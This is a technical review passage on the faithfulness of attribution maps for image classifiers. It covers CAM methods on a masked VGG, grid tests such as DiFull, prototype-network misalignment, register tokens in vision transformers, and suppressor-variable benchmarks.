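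### A VGG network with a blind strip

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) tests this in a trained network, a modified VGG-16. VGG-16 has three dense layers after its last convolutional layer, and the first of them has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map. The researchers permanently set the weights for the bottom nine of the 14 rows of cells to zero. The top five rows lie over the first 80 rows of pixels, but their receptive fields extend down to row 170, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, have no effect on the output.

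The masked network classified 66.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. The researchers think accuracy fell only slightly because objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be in the centre.

They then made two sets of 100 images. Each image has one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind strip. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. These images have an obvious seam, so for STACK-GEN they had an image generator draw one animal on top of another and cropped the results to put the lower animal mostly in the strip.

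To measure how much of a map $L$ lies in the blind strip, they compared the strip with the whole map:

$$\mu(L) = \frac{\lVert L_{\text{strip}} \rVert_2}{\lVert L \rVert_2}$$

Each norm is the square root of the sum of the squared attributions, so the result is not a share of the total attribution. A faithful map would score 0%, and a map with the same value everywhere would score 49%, because the strip is 24% of the image and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49.

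| Method | What determines the weights | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, with more influence for cells with high values | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | Class score after masking the image with the feature map | 19.9% | 18.5% |
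| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the score without the feature map | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Opti-CAM | A search for the mask that gives the highest class score | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM | Main pattern in the feature maps, regardless of class | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient for each cell | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the methods with one weight per feature map highlighted the blind strip. Grad-CAM's 22.7% means that only about 5% of the map's squared values were in the strip. But the strip contained an animal of the right class, so a reader who saw it highlighted would have good reason to believe that the network had used it. The images were designed to provoke this error, so the figures don't measure how large it is on ordinary photographs.

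EigenCAM did no better than a uniform map. It uses only the feature maps, not the weights that the researchers set to zero. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that maps of this kind barely change when the weights in the final part of the classifier are randomized. Grad-CAM had passed earlier checks with random weights, so those checks evidently do not detect the blind-strip error.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the error occurs in a simpler network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid to zero and draw all other weights at random, as one would before training. If the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected attribution is positive at every cell whose image patch is not completely black, including cells in the blind half. The guaranteed minimum is higher for brighter patches.

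This is an average over random networks, and it is positive partly because of the final ReLU. Before the ReLU, each cell's weighted sum is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average is positive even though any given cell is blank in about half of the networks. The theorem therefore shows that nothing in Grad-CAM prevents it from highlighting the blind half, but it doesn't show how much Grad-CAM will highlight that half after training. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that some networks stay close to their initial weights during training, but the experiment with the masked VGG is better evidence about trained networks.

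### A separate weight for each location

HiResCAM omits the averaging. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply each cell by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In the example with two cells, HiResCAM gives 2 and 0, the actual contributions. The formula is gradient times input, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. If only one dense layer follows these maps, the logit is a weighted sum of their cells plus a constant, and HiResCAM shows each cell's exact contribution to that sum, except where the contribution is negative. This is not guaranteed with more dense layers. The masked VGG has three, but HiResCAM still assigns zero to its unused cells because their gradients are zero.

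Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, shows that HiResCAM gives each location its Shapley value if the rest of the network is approximated by a linear function. This adds little for networks with several dense layers, since the approximation removes all interactions between locations. In favor of Grad-CAM, Cai argues that averaging the gradients keeps more of the image's layout, because feature maps reliably preserve that layout while gradients can be noisy or close to zero. Averaging may produce better-looking maps, but the zero gradients in the masked VGG correctly show that the network doesn't use those cells.

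Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on photographs of 20 kinds of objects, using variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one dense layer. They showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet variant without naming the methods. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of the answers rated the Grad-CAM map as more focused, and 13% chose the HiResCAM map. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly more with the objects' outlines (31.8% versus 29.1%). However, HiResCAM provably shows each cell's contribution in these networks, so the Grad-CAM maps were less faithful even though people generally found them more coherent and plausible.

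On chest scans, Grad-CAM made it seem that a network had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. An unfaithful map can therefore make a network look worse or better than it is.

For many common networks, however, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer. ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet normally average each feature map over all its cells before a single dense layer, an operation called global average pooling. Every cell of a feature map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses nothing. Draelos and Carin prove this equivalence, and it is why they had to modify their networks to compare the two methods.

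Global average pooling may also help explain why Grad-CAM does well in some other tests. *NObSP* (2026) reports a deletion test that removes whole regions, run on four networks and six datasets. Grad-CAM had the best average score, 0.606 (higher is better). At least two of the networks, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, use global average pooling. However, EigenCAM scored 0.572 even though it doesn't use the class, so the test doesn't separate methods very sharply.

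HiResCAM makes the opposite error in the masked VGG. It assigns zero to all nine unused rows of cells, so everything below pixel row 88 is blank after enlargement. This is 61% of the image, but only 24% of the image is invisible to the network. The pixels in rows 89 to 170 can affect the score because the convolutions carry their information up into the cells that the dense layer uses. HiResCAM identifies the right cells but assigns their information to the pixels directly beneath them rather than to the pixels it came from. When Grad-CAM highlights this middle band, it is right about the pixels only by accident, because the dense layer ignores the cells there.

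### Grids of images with separate outputs

A fixed blind strip tests one network and one region. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) makes the test more flexible by arranging four images in a 2 × 2 grid and controlling which of them can affect each output. Each image is one that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the image whose class is being explained, so a map that spreads attribution evenly scores 25% and a perfect map scores 100%.

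They compared three versions:

- In the grid pointing game, an older test, the network processes the whole grid and produces one logit per class. All four images have different classes, but any of them can affect any logit. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, the fur of one may really raise the score of the other, so attribution to the "wrong" image is not necessarily a mistake.
- In DiFull, each image goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own output. No other image can affect that output, and any attribution to one is an error.
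- In DiPart, the convolutional layers process the whole grid, but each output pools only the cells centred on its own image. Pixels from neighbouring images can still have some influence through overlapping receptive fields.

In DiFull and DiPart, the bottom-right image has the same class as the top-left one. This reveals methods that highlight everything resembling the class, whether or not the output depends on it.

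Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while gradient methods usually explain everything from the pixels onwards. To compare them fairly, Rao and colleagues applied every method to the pixels, to a middle layer and to the final convolutional layer. They tested VGG11 and ResNet-18, then extended the work to seven convolutional networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), with similar results.

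| Method | DiFull | Grid pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Near perfect at every layer | Poor at the pixels, good at the final layer |
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | Near perfect at every layer | Poor at the pixels, still noisy at the final layer |
| Grad-CAM | Fails, even at the final layer | Poor at early layers, good at the final layer |
| Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM | Fail, even at the final layer | Better at the final layer, but still uneven |
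| Layer-CAM (positive gradients, separate for each cell) | Near perfect at the pixels and the final layer | Weak at the pixels |
| Occlusion | Near perfect at the pixels, slightly worse at later layers | Improves towards the final layer |
| RISE (random masks) | Poor at every layer | Poor at every layer |

The results for DiPart were very similar, except that gradient methods were somewhat less accurate at the pixel level. Part of that drop may not reflect attribution errors, because pixels just across the border can affect the output in DiPart.

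Grad-CAM fails for the same reason as in the masked VGG. For the top-left output, the gradients are zero in the other three quarters of the grid, but Grad-CAM averages them over the whole grid and applies the resulting weights to all four quarters. If the top-left and bottom-right images were identical, their feature maps would be too, so Grad-CAM would give both the same attribution and could score at most 50%.

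This also happens in the ResNets, where Grad-CAM and HiResCAM normally agree. DiFull replaces global average pooling with separate pooling for each image, so the gradients are no longer the same everywhere. The test therefore shows what Grad-CAM does when an output uses only part of the grid, not that Grad-CAM maps of ordinary ResNets contain this error.

RISE fails for another reason. A random mask that shows part of the relevant image usually shows parts of the others too, and RISE credits all the visible pixels. With only 1,000 masks, this noise doesn't average out.

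Rao and colleagues describe DiFull as a necessary but not sufficient test. Guided backpropagation passes it because no signal can travel back through a connection that does not exist, even though its maps barely depend on the trained weights. A map that highlighted a single irrelevant pixel in the correct image would also score 100%. The test cannot detect missing attributions, such as the band that HiResCAM leaves blank.

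Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among each layer's inputs by fixed rules. It did well at every layer in both tests, but its results depend strongly on the chosen rules and can differ between two networks that always give the same outputs. Rao and colleagues showed that rewriting a network can make LRP give high attributions to pixels with no influence.

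At the final layer, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients located the right image about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over them therefore comes from explaining a shorter part of the network. The choice of layer involves a trade-off. Gradient times input, applied to the pixels of the masked VGG, would give zero to the blind strip but not to the whole band above it, though attributions at the pixels are noisy and hard to read.

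Blurring can reduce this noise. Rao and colleagues blurred pixel-level Integrated Gradients with a window 257 pixels wide, on grids 448 pixels wide, and the blurred maps beat final-layer Grad-CAM in the grid pointing game on VGG11. Blurring makes positive and negative attributions in the same neighbourhood cancel out, which leaves something closer to the neighbourhood's net contribution. It also spread some attribution across the borders between images, so the DiFull score fell slightly. Blurring improved gradient times input in the same way on VGG11, but not on ResNet-18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, a step that recentres the values inside the network.

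In vision transformers, attention mixes information between patches. Rao and colleagues left these networks to future work. *DAVE* (2026) introduces an attribution method for them and tests it with the grid pointing game, in which all the images in the grid can affect the output.

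## Image patches whose internal representation holds information from elsewhere

In the masked VGG network, HiResCAM found the right cells of the last feature maps but assigned their scores to the wrong pixels. This error comes from the common assumption that a cell of a network's internal grid describes the patch of image beneath it. Researchers have tested this assumption in prototype networks, which compare cells with learned parts of objects, and in vision transformers, in which every layer mixes information from different patches.

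### Boxes around learned parts

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with typical parts of each class. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of vectors. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) gives a typical case in which a 224 × 224 pixel image becomes a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell lies over 32 × 32 pixels. The network also learns several prototypes per class, which are vectors of the same length as those in the grid. *This looks like what?* (2025) describes a training step that replaces each prototype with the vector of a patch from a training image, so that every prototype has a corresponding image patch.

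For a new image $x$, ProtoPNet compares each prototype $p$ with the vector $z_j$ of every cell and keeps the highest similarity:

$$g_p(x) = \max_j \; \log\frac{\lVert z_j - p\rVert + 1}{\lVert z_j - p\rVert + \eta}$$

Here $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A linear layer then computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these similarities. Before fine-tuning, the weight is 1 for the class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others.

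ProtoPNet's explanation is a box drawn on the image. To place it, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the image, selects the 10% of pixels with the highest values and draws the smallest rectangle that contains them. The box therefore covers at least a tenth of the image, about the area of five cells. This calculation doesn't include the size of the cells' receptive fields, which can cover the whole image in a deep network, so pixels outside the box may affect the similarity too. The assumption persists in newer work. *OPAL* (2026) describes a prototype network that takes each prototype's score from a single cell of the last convolutional stage, and it calls the corresponding image patch the "exact evidence".

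### Changing pixels outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested ProtoPNet and three related networks on photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew its box. They then changed only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower the similarity. If the box contained all the evidence for the prototype, these changes would not affect the similarity.

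They measured the effect in four ways:

- Location change is 1 minus the overlap between the old box $b$ and the new box $b'$, or $1 - |b \cap b'| / |b \cup b'|$.
- Activation change is the relative fall in the prototype's similarity.
- Rank change is the number of prototypes from other classes that overtake it.
- Accuracy change is the loss of classification accuracy.

The table gives averages over three training runs with a ResNet-34 as the convolutional part. Each cell gives the figure for the standard network, then the figure for the best version with a correction that Sacha and colleagues propose.

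| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% → 8.5% | 23.7% → 1.7% | 13.5 → 1.6 | 68.2% → 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% → 9.0% | 3.4% → 0.1% | 2.9 → 0.4 | 75.8% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% → 30.0% | 11.2% → 8.4% | 4.5 → 4.1 | 76.0% → 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% → 20.7% | 6.5% → 1.7% | 12.7 → 6.2 | 70.4% → 78.0% |

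The standard ProtoPNet's highest similarity fell by almost a quarter although nothing inside the box had changed, and the model's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. With VGG-16 in place of the ResNet, the activation changed by only 7.0%. Sacha and colleagues think this is because VGG-16 has narrower receptive fields.

These are worst-case figures, because the procedure searches for the most damaging changes. They show that pixels outside the box can affect the similarity, but not how much an ordinary background does. The activation change is also hard to compare between networks because it depends on the similarity formula. In ProtoPNet's formula, the similarity falls by about 25% when the distance between the two vectors grows from 0.1 to 0.2, but by a much smaller percentage when it grows from 1.1 to 1.2. TesNet uses a different formula, and Sacha and colleagues suspect that this is the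 main reason for its low activation change.

Their correction has two parts. The first part runs each training image through the network, runs it again with everything blacked out except the region a prototype highlighted, and penalises differences between the two similarity maps. This makes training about 40% slower. The second part covers random rectangles with grey or noise in half the training images.

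The rectangles alone lowered ProtoPNet's activation change to 5.0% and gave it higher accuracy on altered images (77.0%) than both parts together did. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general resistance to disturbed pixels rather than from evidence moving into the box. Attacking the pixels *inside* the box as well would help to distinguish these explanations, since a network that had only become more resistant should also withstand that attack better.

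*ProtoQuant* (2026) reports results on the same benchmark for a newer prototype network. Its activation change was 6.80 with a convolutional network as the first stage but only 0.07 with a transformer, which the paper attributes to the stability of global attention. The low figure doesn't show that the transformer's tokens hold information only about their own patches. Global attention gives distant pixels more ways to influence a token, so the attack may have failed for some other reason.

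### Tokens that describe the whole image

Every layer of a vision transformer adds information from other patches to a token. After many layers, a token may no longer mainly represent its own patch, and some clearly don't. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found tokens with unusually large norms (vector lengths), mostly in uninformative parts of the background, that the network had repurposed for internal computations. A patch of plain sky looks much like its neighbours, so little is lost when information about the whole image overwrites its token. The large-norm tokens appear as bright spots in empty areas of attention maps. Darcet and colleagues added registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch and can hold such information instead.

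Later studies define and remove these tokens in different ways. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the 2% of tokens with the largest norms as outliers. Every network has such tokens by this definition, so they are evidence of a problem only if they differ from other tokens in some other way. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high norms to particular neurons and removes them by editing those neurons' activations, without retraining the network.

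Registers make attention maps look cleaner, but a clean map may say little about the output. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied the class token ("CLS" in their title), the extra token from which a transformer usually computes its answer. In a network with registers, attention in the last layer gives the class token

$$o = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{patches}} a_i v_i \;+ \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

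where $a$ is an attention weight and $v$ is a token's value vector. An attention map shows only the weights $a_i$ of the patches, so it can explain the output only if the first sum accounts for most of it.

They examined four sizes of DINOv2, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. In the two smaller networks, the class token attended mainly to patches, but in the two larger ones it attended more to registers. They then removed one of the two sums and checked, over a large set of images, whether the remaining output still placed the same images close together. In the smaller networks, the patches alone reproduced the full output almost perfectly. In the largest network, the registers alone came closer to the full output than the patches alone did.

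They also trained a classifier on the full output and tested it on the patch sum, where it did poorly for the two larger networks. The classifier evidently depended on more than the patch sum, though the patches might still contain class information in a form it had not learned to use.

In one example, the largest network's attention map looked clean, but the patch sum had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output, so the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. The mismatch was smaller for other images.

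The class token can also store information, so removing the registers doesn't solve the problem. Each layer adds what the class token gathers by attention to the token's previous state. In the last layer of the largest DINOv2 without registers, this previous state outweighed the patches' contribution, and the class token was already close to its final value one layer earlier. Lappe and Giese therefore recommend building networks without registers and without a class token in the hidden layers.

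The information in registers and class tokens still comes from the image, since earlier layers collected it from the patches. A map of the last layer can't show which patches it came from, but a method that traces the score through all the layers might.

### How background patches take in global information

Patches also attend to the class token, which gives them a summary of the whole image. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) argue in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* that this is an important cause of the high-norm tokens.

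A "rogue" patch shows only background but receives more attention from the class token in the last layer than any patch of the object does. In DINOv2-L, which has 24 layers, these patches began to attend unusually strongly to the class token around layers 13 to 15. Their norms rose sharply around layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20.

A simplified calculation shows how patches could come to resemble the class token. It leaves out everything except attention and the addition of each token's previous state, and assumes that the class token's direction stays fixed. If every patch gives the class token at least a share $\varepsilon$ of its attention, then

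$$\rho_{\ell+1} \le \Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)\rho_\ell$$

where $\rho_\ell$ is the largest distance between a patch token and the class token in layer $\ell$, divided by the norm of the class token. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the value that rogue patches reached at their peak, the distance would shrink to about a tenth of its original size in ten layers. But in this model all patches converge on the class token, so it can't explain why only some of them do in practice, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

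Their stronger evidence comes from experiments in which they limited how much patches could attend to the class token. They redistributed the excess attention among the other tokens and did not change the class token's own attention weights. In DINOv2-L, the norms of the rogue patches fell steadily as the limit became stricter. The table compares unrestricted networks with networks in which patches could not attend to the class token.

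| Network | Norm of rogue patches, unrestricted | Norm of rogue patches, blocked | Norm of other background, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 523 | 124 | 49 |
| DINOv2-g (the largest) | 478 | 53 | 50 |
| OpenCLIP-L (trained on images with captions) | 109 | 89 | 24 |

In DINOv2-L, blocking also cut the share of the class token's attention that went to rogue patches from 0.286 to 0.115.

When the norms of the rogue patches fell, the average norm of the other background patches fell slightly too, so there is no sign that the excess norm moved to other patches. This matters because the researchers chose the rogue patches for being extreme, and almost any disturbance might have made them less extreme while other patches took their place. Attention to the class token seems to explain nearly all of the excess norm in DINOv2-g and most of it in DINOv2-L. In OpenCLIP, the norms fell by only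 18%, so most of the excess there must have other causes.

Ma and colleagues repaired the networks in three ways. The first blocked this attention without changing any weights, the second also removed directions associated with the class token from the patches' value vectors, and the third fine-tuned the whole network. They then turned the class token's attention map into an outline of the object and measured its overlap with the true outline. For DINOv2-g, the overlap rose from 0.47 to 0.60 with blocking and to 0.68 with the edited value vectors, compared with 0.61 for a version trained with registers.

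A better outline makes a map more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. Applying Lappe and Giese's test to the repaired networks would show whether their outputs now depend on the patches the maps highlight. Even if they do, the maps would explain the repaired networks, not the original ones.

### More than a hundred Grad-CAM maps of one dog

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional feature maps, which have no exact equivalent in a transformer. It can use the tokens before or after attention, the attention weights themselves, or the output of later steps in the same layer. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang et al., 2026) lists six such places. Grad-CAM's weights can come from the gradients of the class token or from the average gradient of the patch tokens. In a standard 12-layer transformer, these choices alone give 6 × 2 × 12 = 144 possible maps.

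For a photograph of a terrier that the network had classified correctly, some maps highlighted the dog, some its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the dog. Maps from intermediate layers often looked more plausible than those from the last layer.

Some last-layer maps were nearly blank because, after the last attention step, the class score depends only on the class token, so its gradients with respect to the patch tokens are zero. Applying weights from the class token to the patch tokens produces a map that isn't blank, but the score still doesn't depend on those patch tokens. A similar error occurred in the masked VGG, where Grad-CAM applied weights from the visible cells to cells that the classifier ignored. The highlighted patches may have influenced the class token in earlier layers, but the map doesn't show whether they did.

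Wall and colleagues also read 175 papers that had applied Grad-CAM or a related method to transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods for convolutional networks, and just 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on an earlier one. The papers came from a few publishers with open archives, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. If a paper doesn't specify which version it used, readers can't reproduce the map or tell whether the researchers picked the most convincing of many. Readers also need to know the version used in a test of faithfulness. For example, Jia and colleagues tested one of these versions when they found that Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny did no better than a random order.

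### Keeping the stable part of the gradient

One way around the choice of layer is to trace the score back to the pixels. Gradients do this, but in transformers they are noisy and often show the grid of patches. *DAVE* separates the gradient into two parts and discards one of them. It writes each layer as a matrix that depends on the input, applied to that same input, plus a constant:

$$F(X) = L(X)\,X + B$$

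In an attention layer, for example, $L(X)$ contains the attention weights. By the product rule, the derivative has two terms:

$$DF = \underbrace{L(X)}_{\text{effective transformation}} + \underbrace{\big(DL(X)\big)X}_{\text{operator variation}}$$

The first term of the gradient is what the layer does to this input, and the second is how the layer's behaviour would change if the input changed slightly. For the one-number layer $F(x) = x \cdot x$ at $x = 3$, each term is 3, so the gradient is 6. Gradient times input gives 6 × 3 = 18, but the output is 9. Multiplying the input by the first term alone gives 3 × 3 = 9, which matches the output.

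DAVE keeps only the first term, computed for the whole network by holding quantities such as attention weights fixed on the way back. It does this for 50 altered copies of the image, with random mirroring, rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to a tenth of the image and added noise. It then undoes the movements, averages the results and multiplies them by the image:

$$\text{DAVE}(X) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\epsilon}\big[\tau^{-1}\big(W(\tau(X+\epsilon))\big)\big] \odot X$$

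Here $W$ is the effective transformation of the whole network, $\tau$ is a random movement and $\epsilon$ is noise. Patterns that stay fixed to the patch grid when the image moves tend to average out, while patterns that move with the object remain.

DAVE scored highest in the grid pointing game on all four transformers tested, with scores between 51.3% and 65.8%, where spreading attribution evenly would score 25%. Its lead over the next best method ranged from 1.4 to 11.9 percentage points. It also did best in a deletion test that blackened the least important pixels first. Maps that leave the object whole until the end do well on that test, so a high score may reflect coherence as well as faithfulness.

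Discarding this term misses some effects of context. If a patch matters only because it makes the class token attend more to a second patch, the first patch gets no credit when the attention weights are held fixed. Averaging over altered copies doesn't restore the credit, because the method holds the weights fixed in every copy. The mirroring would also be a poor choice for a class defined by which of two objects is on the left, because it swaps left and right.

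B-cos networks are built so that their own weights provide a faithful explanation of each output. On one of them, DAVE raised the score in the grid pointing game from 79.7% to 84.0%, and the share of attribution inside the object's bounding box from 69.4% to 78.6%. If the network's own explanation already describes the computation accurately, these gains come from smoothing it and do not make it more faithful.

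### A transformer that adds up its patches

Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, changed the classifier instead of the attribution method. Their transformer for medical images computes its answer from the final patch tokens and not from the class token. A small network gives each final token $e_i$ a weight $\alpha_i$, with all the weights adding up to one, and the logit of class $c$ is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_i \alpha_i\, w_c^{\top} e_i$$

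where $b_c$ and $w_c$ are the constant and the weights for that class. Each term is the exact contribution of one final token, much as each patch score is in BagNet. A penalty during training encourages the network to give most of the weight to a few tokens.

Unlike BagNet's patches, these tokens have exchanged information in every layer. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second step, which they describe as approximate, to find the input patches that contributed to each influential token. They train a separate network to estimate, from a token's first and last states, what the last state contains beyond the original patch. They then compare this estimate with every input patch and add up the matches for the tokens with the highest weights.

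To make the estimate comparable with input patches, training pulls it towards the token's own original patch, even though the estimate is supposed to represent information from elsewhere. A close match with an input patch may therefore mean only that the patch resembles the original one, not that information flowed from it. The final map also uses the weights $\alpha_i$ rather than the contributions to a class, so it is the same for every class and can include tokens that count against the predicted class.

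SAP-ViT was more accurate than a standard transformer on all four medical datasets, for example 99.3% against 97.3% on brain scans. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score for its maps (higher is better). "Without alignment" means training omitted the pull towards the original patch.

| Dataset | SAP-ViT | SAP-ViT without alignment | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.333 | 0.087 | 0.183 (attention rollout) |
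| COVID chest X-rays | 0.228 | 0.202 | 0.143 (attention rollout) |
| Pneumonia chest X-rays | 0.130 | 0.106 | 0.248 (LIME) |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.171 | 0.161 | 0.163 (Grad-CAM) |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that SAP-ViT did worse on pneumonia because the signs of the disease are spread over the lungs, whereas the network tends to rely on a few patches.

The comparison with other methods is not quite fair, because those methods explained the standard transformer. SAP-ViT learned to rely on a few patches, so restoring a few patches may recover its prediction sooner, however good the map is. On the brain scans, SAP-ViT led only because of the insertion test. Attention rollout had the better deletion score (0.371 against SAP-ViT's 0.400).

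The versions without alignment are more informative because they share the same kind of classifier. Zhang and colleagues warn that the comparison with input patches may not be meaningful without alignment, yet on three of the four datasets the method scored almost as well without it. Either the mapping back to the input adds little on those datasets, or the test can hardly detect what it adds. A simple way to check is to draw each final token's contribution at its own position, without any mapping, and run the same test.

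## Test images in which the informative pixels are known

Grid tests change the network's connections, but researchers can also control the images instead. If they generate the images themselves, they know which pixels differ between the classes and can check whether attribution maps highlight them. However, a good classifier may also use pixels that contain no information about the class.

### A pixel that only cancels noise

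Consider an image with two pixels, whose values are measured from mid-grey, so that negative values are darker than mid-grey. The first pixel lies on an object that is bright in one class ($z = 1$) and dark in the other ($z = -1$). The second lies on the background. The lighting varies from photograph to photograph and shifts both pixels by the same amount $\eta$:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

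The lighting has nothing to do with the class, so a classifier that sees only the second pixel can do no better than guess. The first pixel is informative but unreliable, because a dark object in strong light can look like a bright object in weak light. The best classifier subtracts the second pixel from the first:

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

This is always correct. The second pixel is a suppressor, a feature that contains no information about the class by itself but helps a model cancel noise in informative features.

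Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse this example and a more general one in which the noise in the two pixels is only partly correlated. If the correlation is $c$ and the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\, s_1}{s_2}$$

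If the correlation is 0.9 and the informative pixel has three times as much noise as the suppressor, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times as large as the informative pixel's.

The table shows attributions for one image of the bright class in weak light, with $z = 1$ and $\eta = -0.6$. The classifier's score is 1.

| Method | $x_1 = 0.4$ (object) | $x_2 = -0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
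| Gradient × input, occlusion, Integrated Gradients, Shapley value (mid-grey baseline) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value with conditional averages | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

The methods in the second row agree because the classifier is linear. They give the background pixel more credit than the object.

The third row uses a version of the Shapley value without a fixed baseline. When a pixel is missing, this version averages the classifier's output over images that match the pixels already present. The background pixel adds nothing if it is added first, but it still gets some credit because, if added second, it removes the uncertainty that the first pixel left. The numbers are for normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

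The pattern method, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014, measures the covariance between each pixel and the classifier's output over many images. The output here is always $z$, which varies with the first pixel but is unrelated to the lighting, so the background pixel gets exactly zero. Wilming and colleagues found a few other methods that give the suppressor zero, and all of them use both the model and statistics of the training data.

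Removal tests give higher scores to maps that highlight the suppressor. Setting the second pixel to zero leaves the classifier with $z + \eta$, so it starts to make mistakes. Wilming and colleagues show that, more generally, removing the suppressor increases the error whenever the noise is correlated.

### Tetrominoes on noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a set of larger images with known informative pixels. Each is a greyscale image of 64 × 64 pixels that contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes familiar from the game Tetris, on a noisy background. There are four versions of the task, with 40,000 images for each combination of task and background:

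- In the linear version, one class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right.
- The multiplicative version uses the same shapes and positions, but the shape scales the background noise instead of being added to it.
- In the XOR version, every image contains both shapes. In one class they are both brighter or both darker than the background, and in the other class one is brighter and one is darker.
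- In the moved-or-rotated version, each image has a T or an L at a random position, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.

The background is white noise (independent random values for each pixel), smoothed noise or an ImageNet photograph. Smoothing averages each noise value with those around it, so neighbouring pixels have similar noise. A network can then use a background pixel beside the T to estimate the noise under the T and subtract it, as the two-pixel classifier does. This doesn't work with white noise, because neighbouring values are unrelated.

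The networks seem to have exploited this. In the linear task, a linear classifier reached 89.7% accuracy on white noise and 100.0% on smoothed noise, even though the shapes were fainter in the smoothed noise (a signal weight of 0.02 instead of 0.03).

Clark and colleagues applied 16 attribution methods to linear classifiers, fully connected networks and convolutional networks, all with an accuracy of about 80% or more. Of their two main scores, one is the share of the total attribution that lies on the informative pixels, and the other depends on how far the attribution would have to move to match the shape. Neither score penalises an attribution map much for leaving out part of the shape, because a network may need only part of it.

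No method did best in every case. Most scores were lower on smoothed noise than on white noise, and the share of attribution on the shape dropped most clearly in the task where the shape was moved or rotated. Networks with similar accuracy also produced very different attribution maps.

The researchers compared these maps with the output of edge filters, which use only the image and know nothing about the classifier. One was the Laplace filter, which adds up a pixel's four direct neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself:

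$$\ell_{i,j} = x_{i-1,j} + x_{i+1,j} + x_{i,j-1} + x_{i,j+1} - 4x_{i,j}$$

The filter's output is close to zero on smooth surfaces and large at edges. On smoothed noise, the filter outperformed nearly all the attribution methods in the XOR and moved-or-rotated tasks.

The filter's success shows that the informative pixels are easy to find without the network, but not that the attribution methods are wrong about what the network does. Smoothed noise has almost no sharp edges, so the tetromino's outline is nearly the only thing the filter can find. Clark and colleagues also warn that the shapes in the moved-or-rotated task are unusually conspicuous, because the networks needed a strong signal to learn the task.

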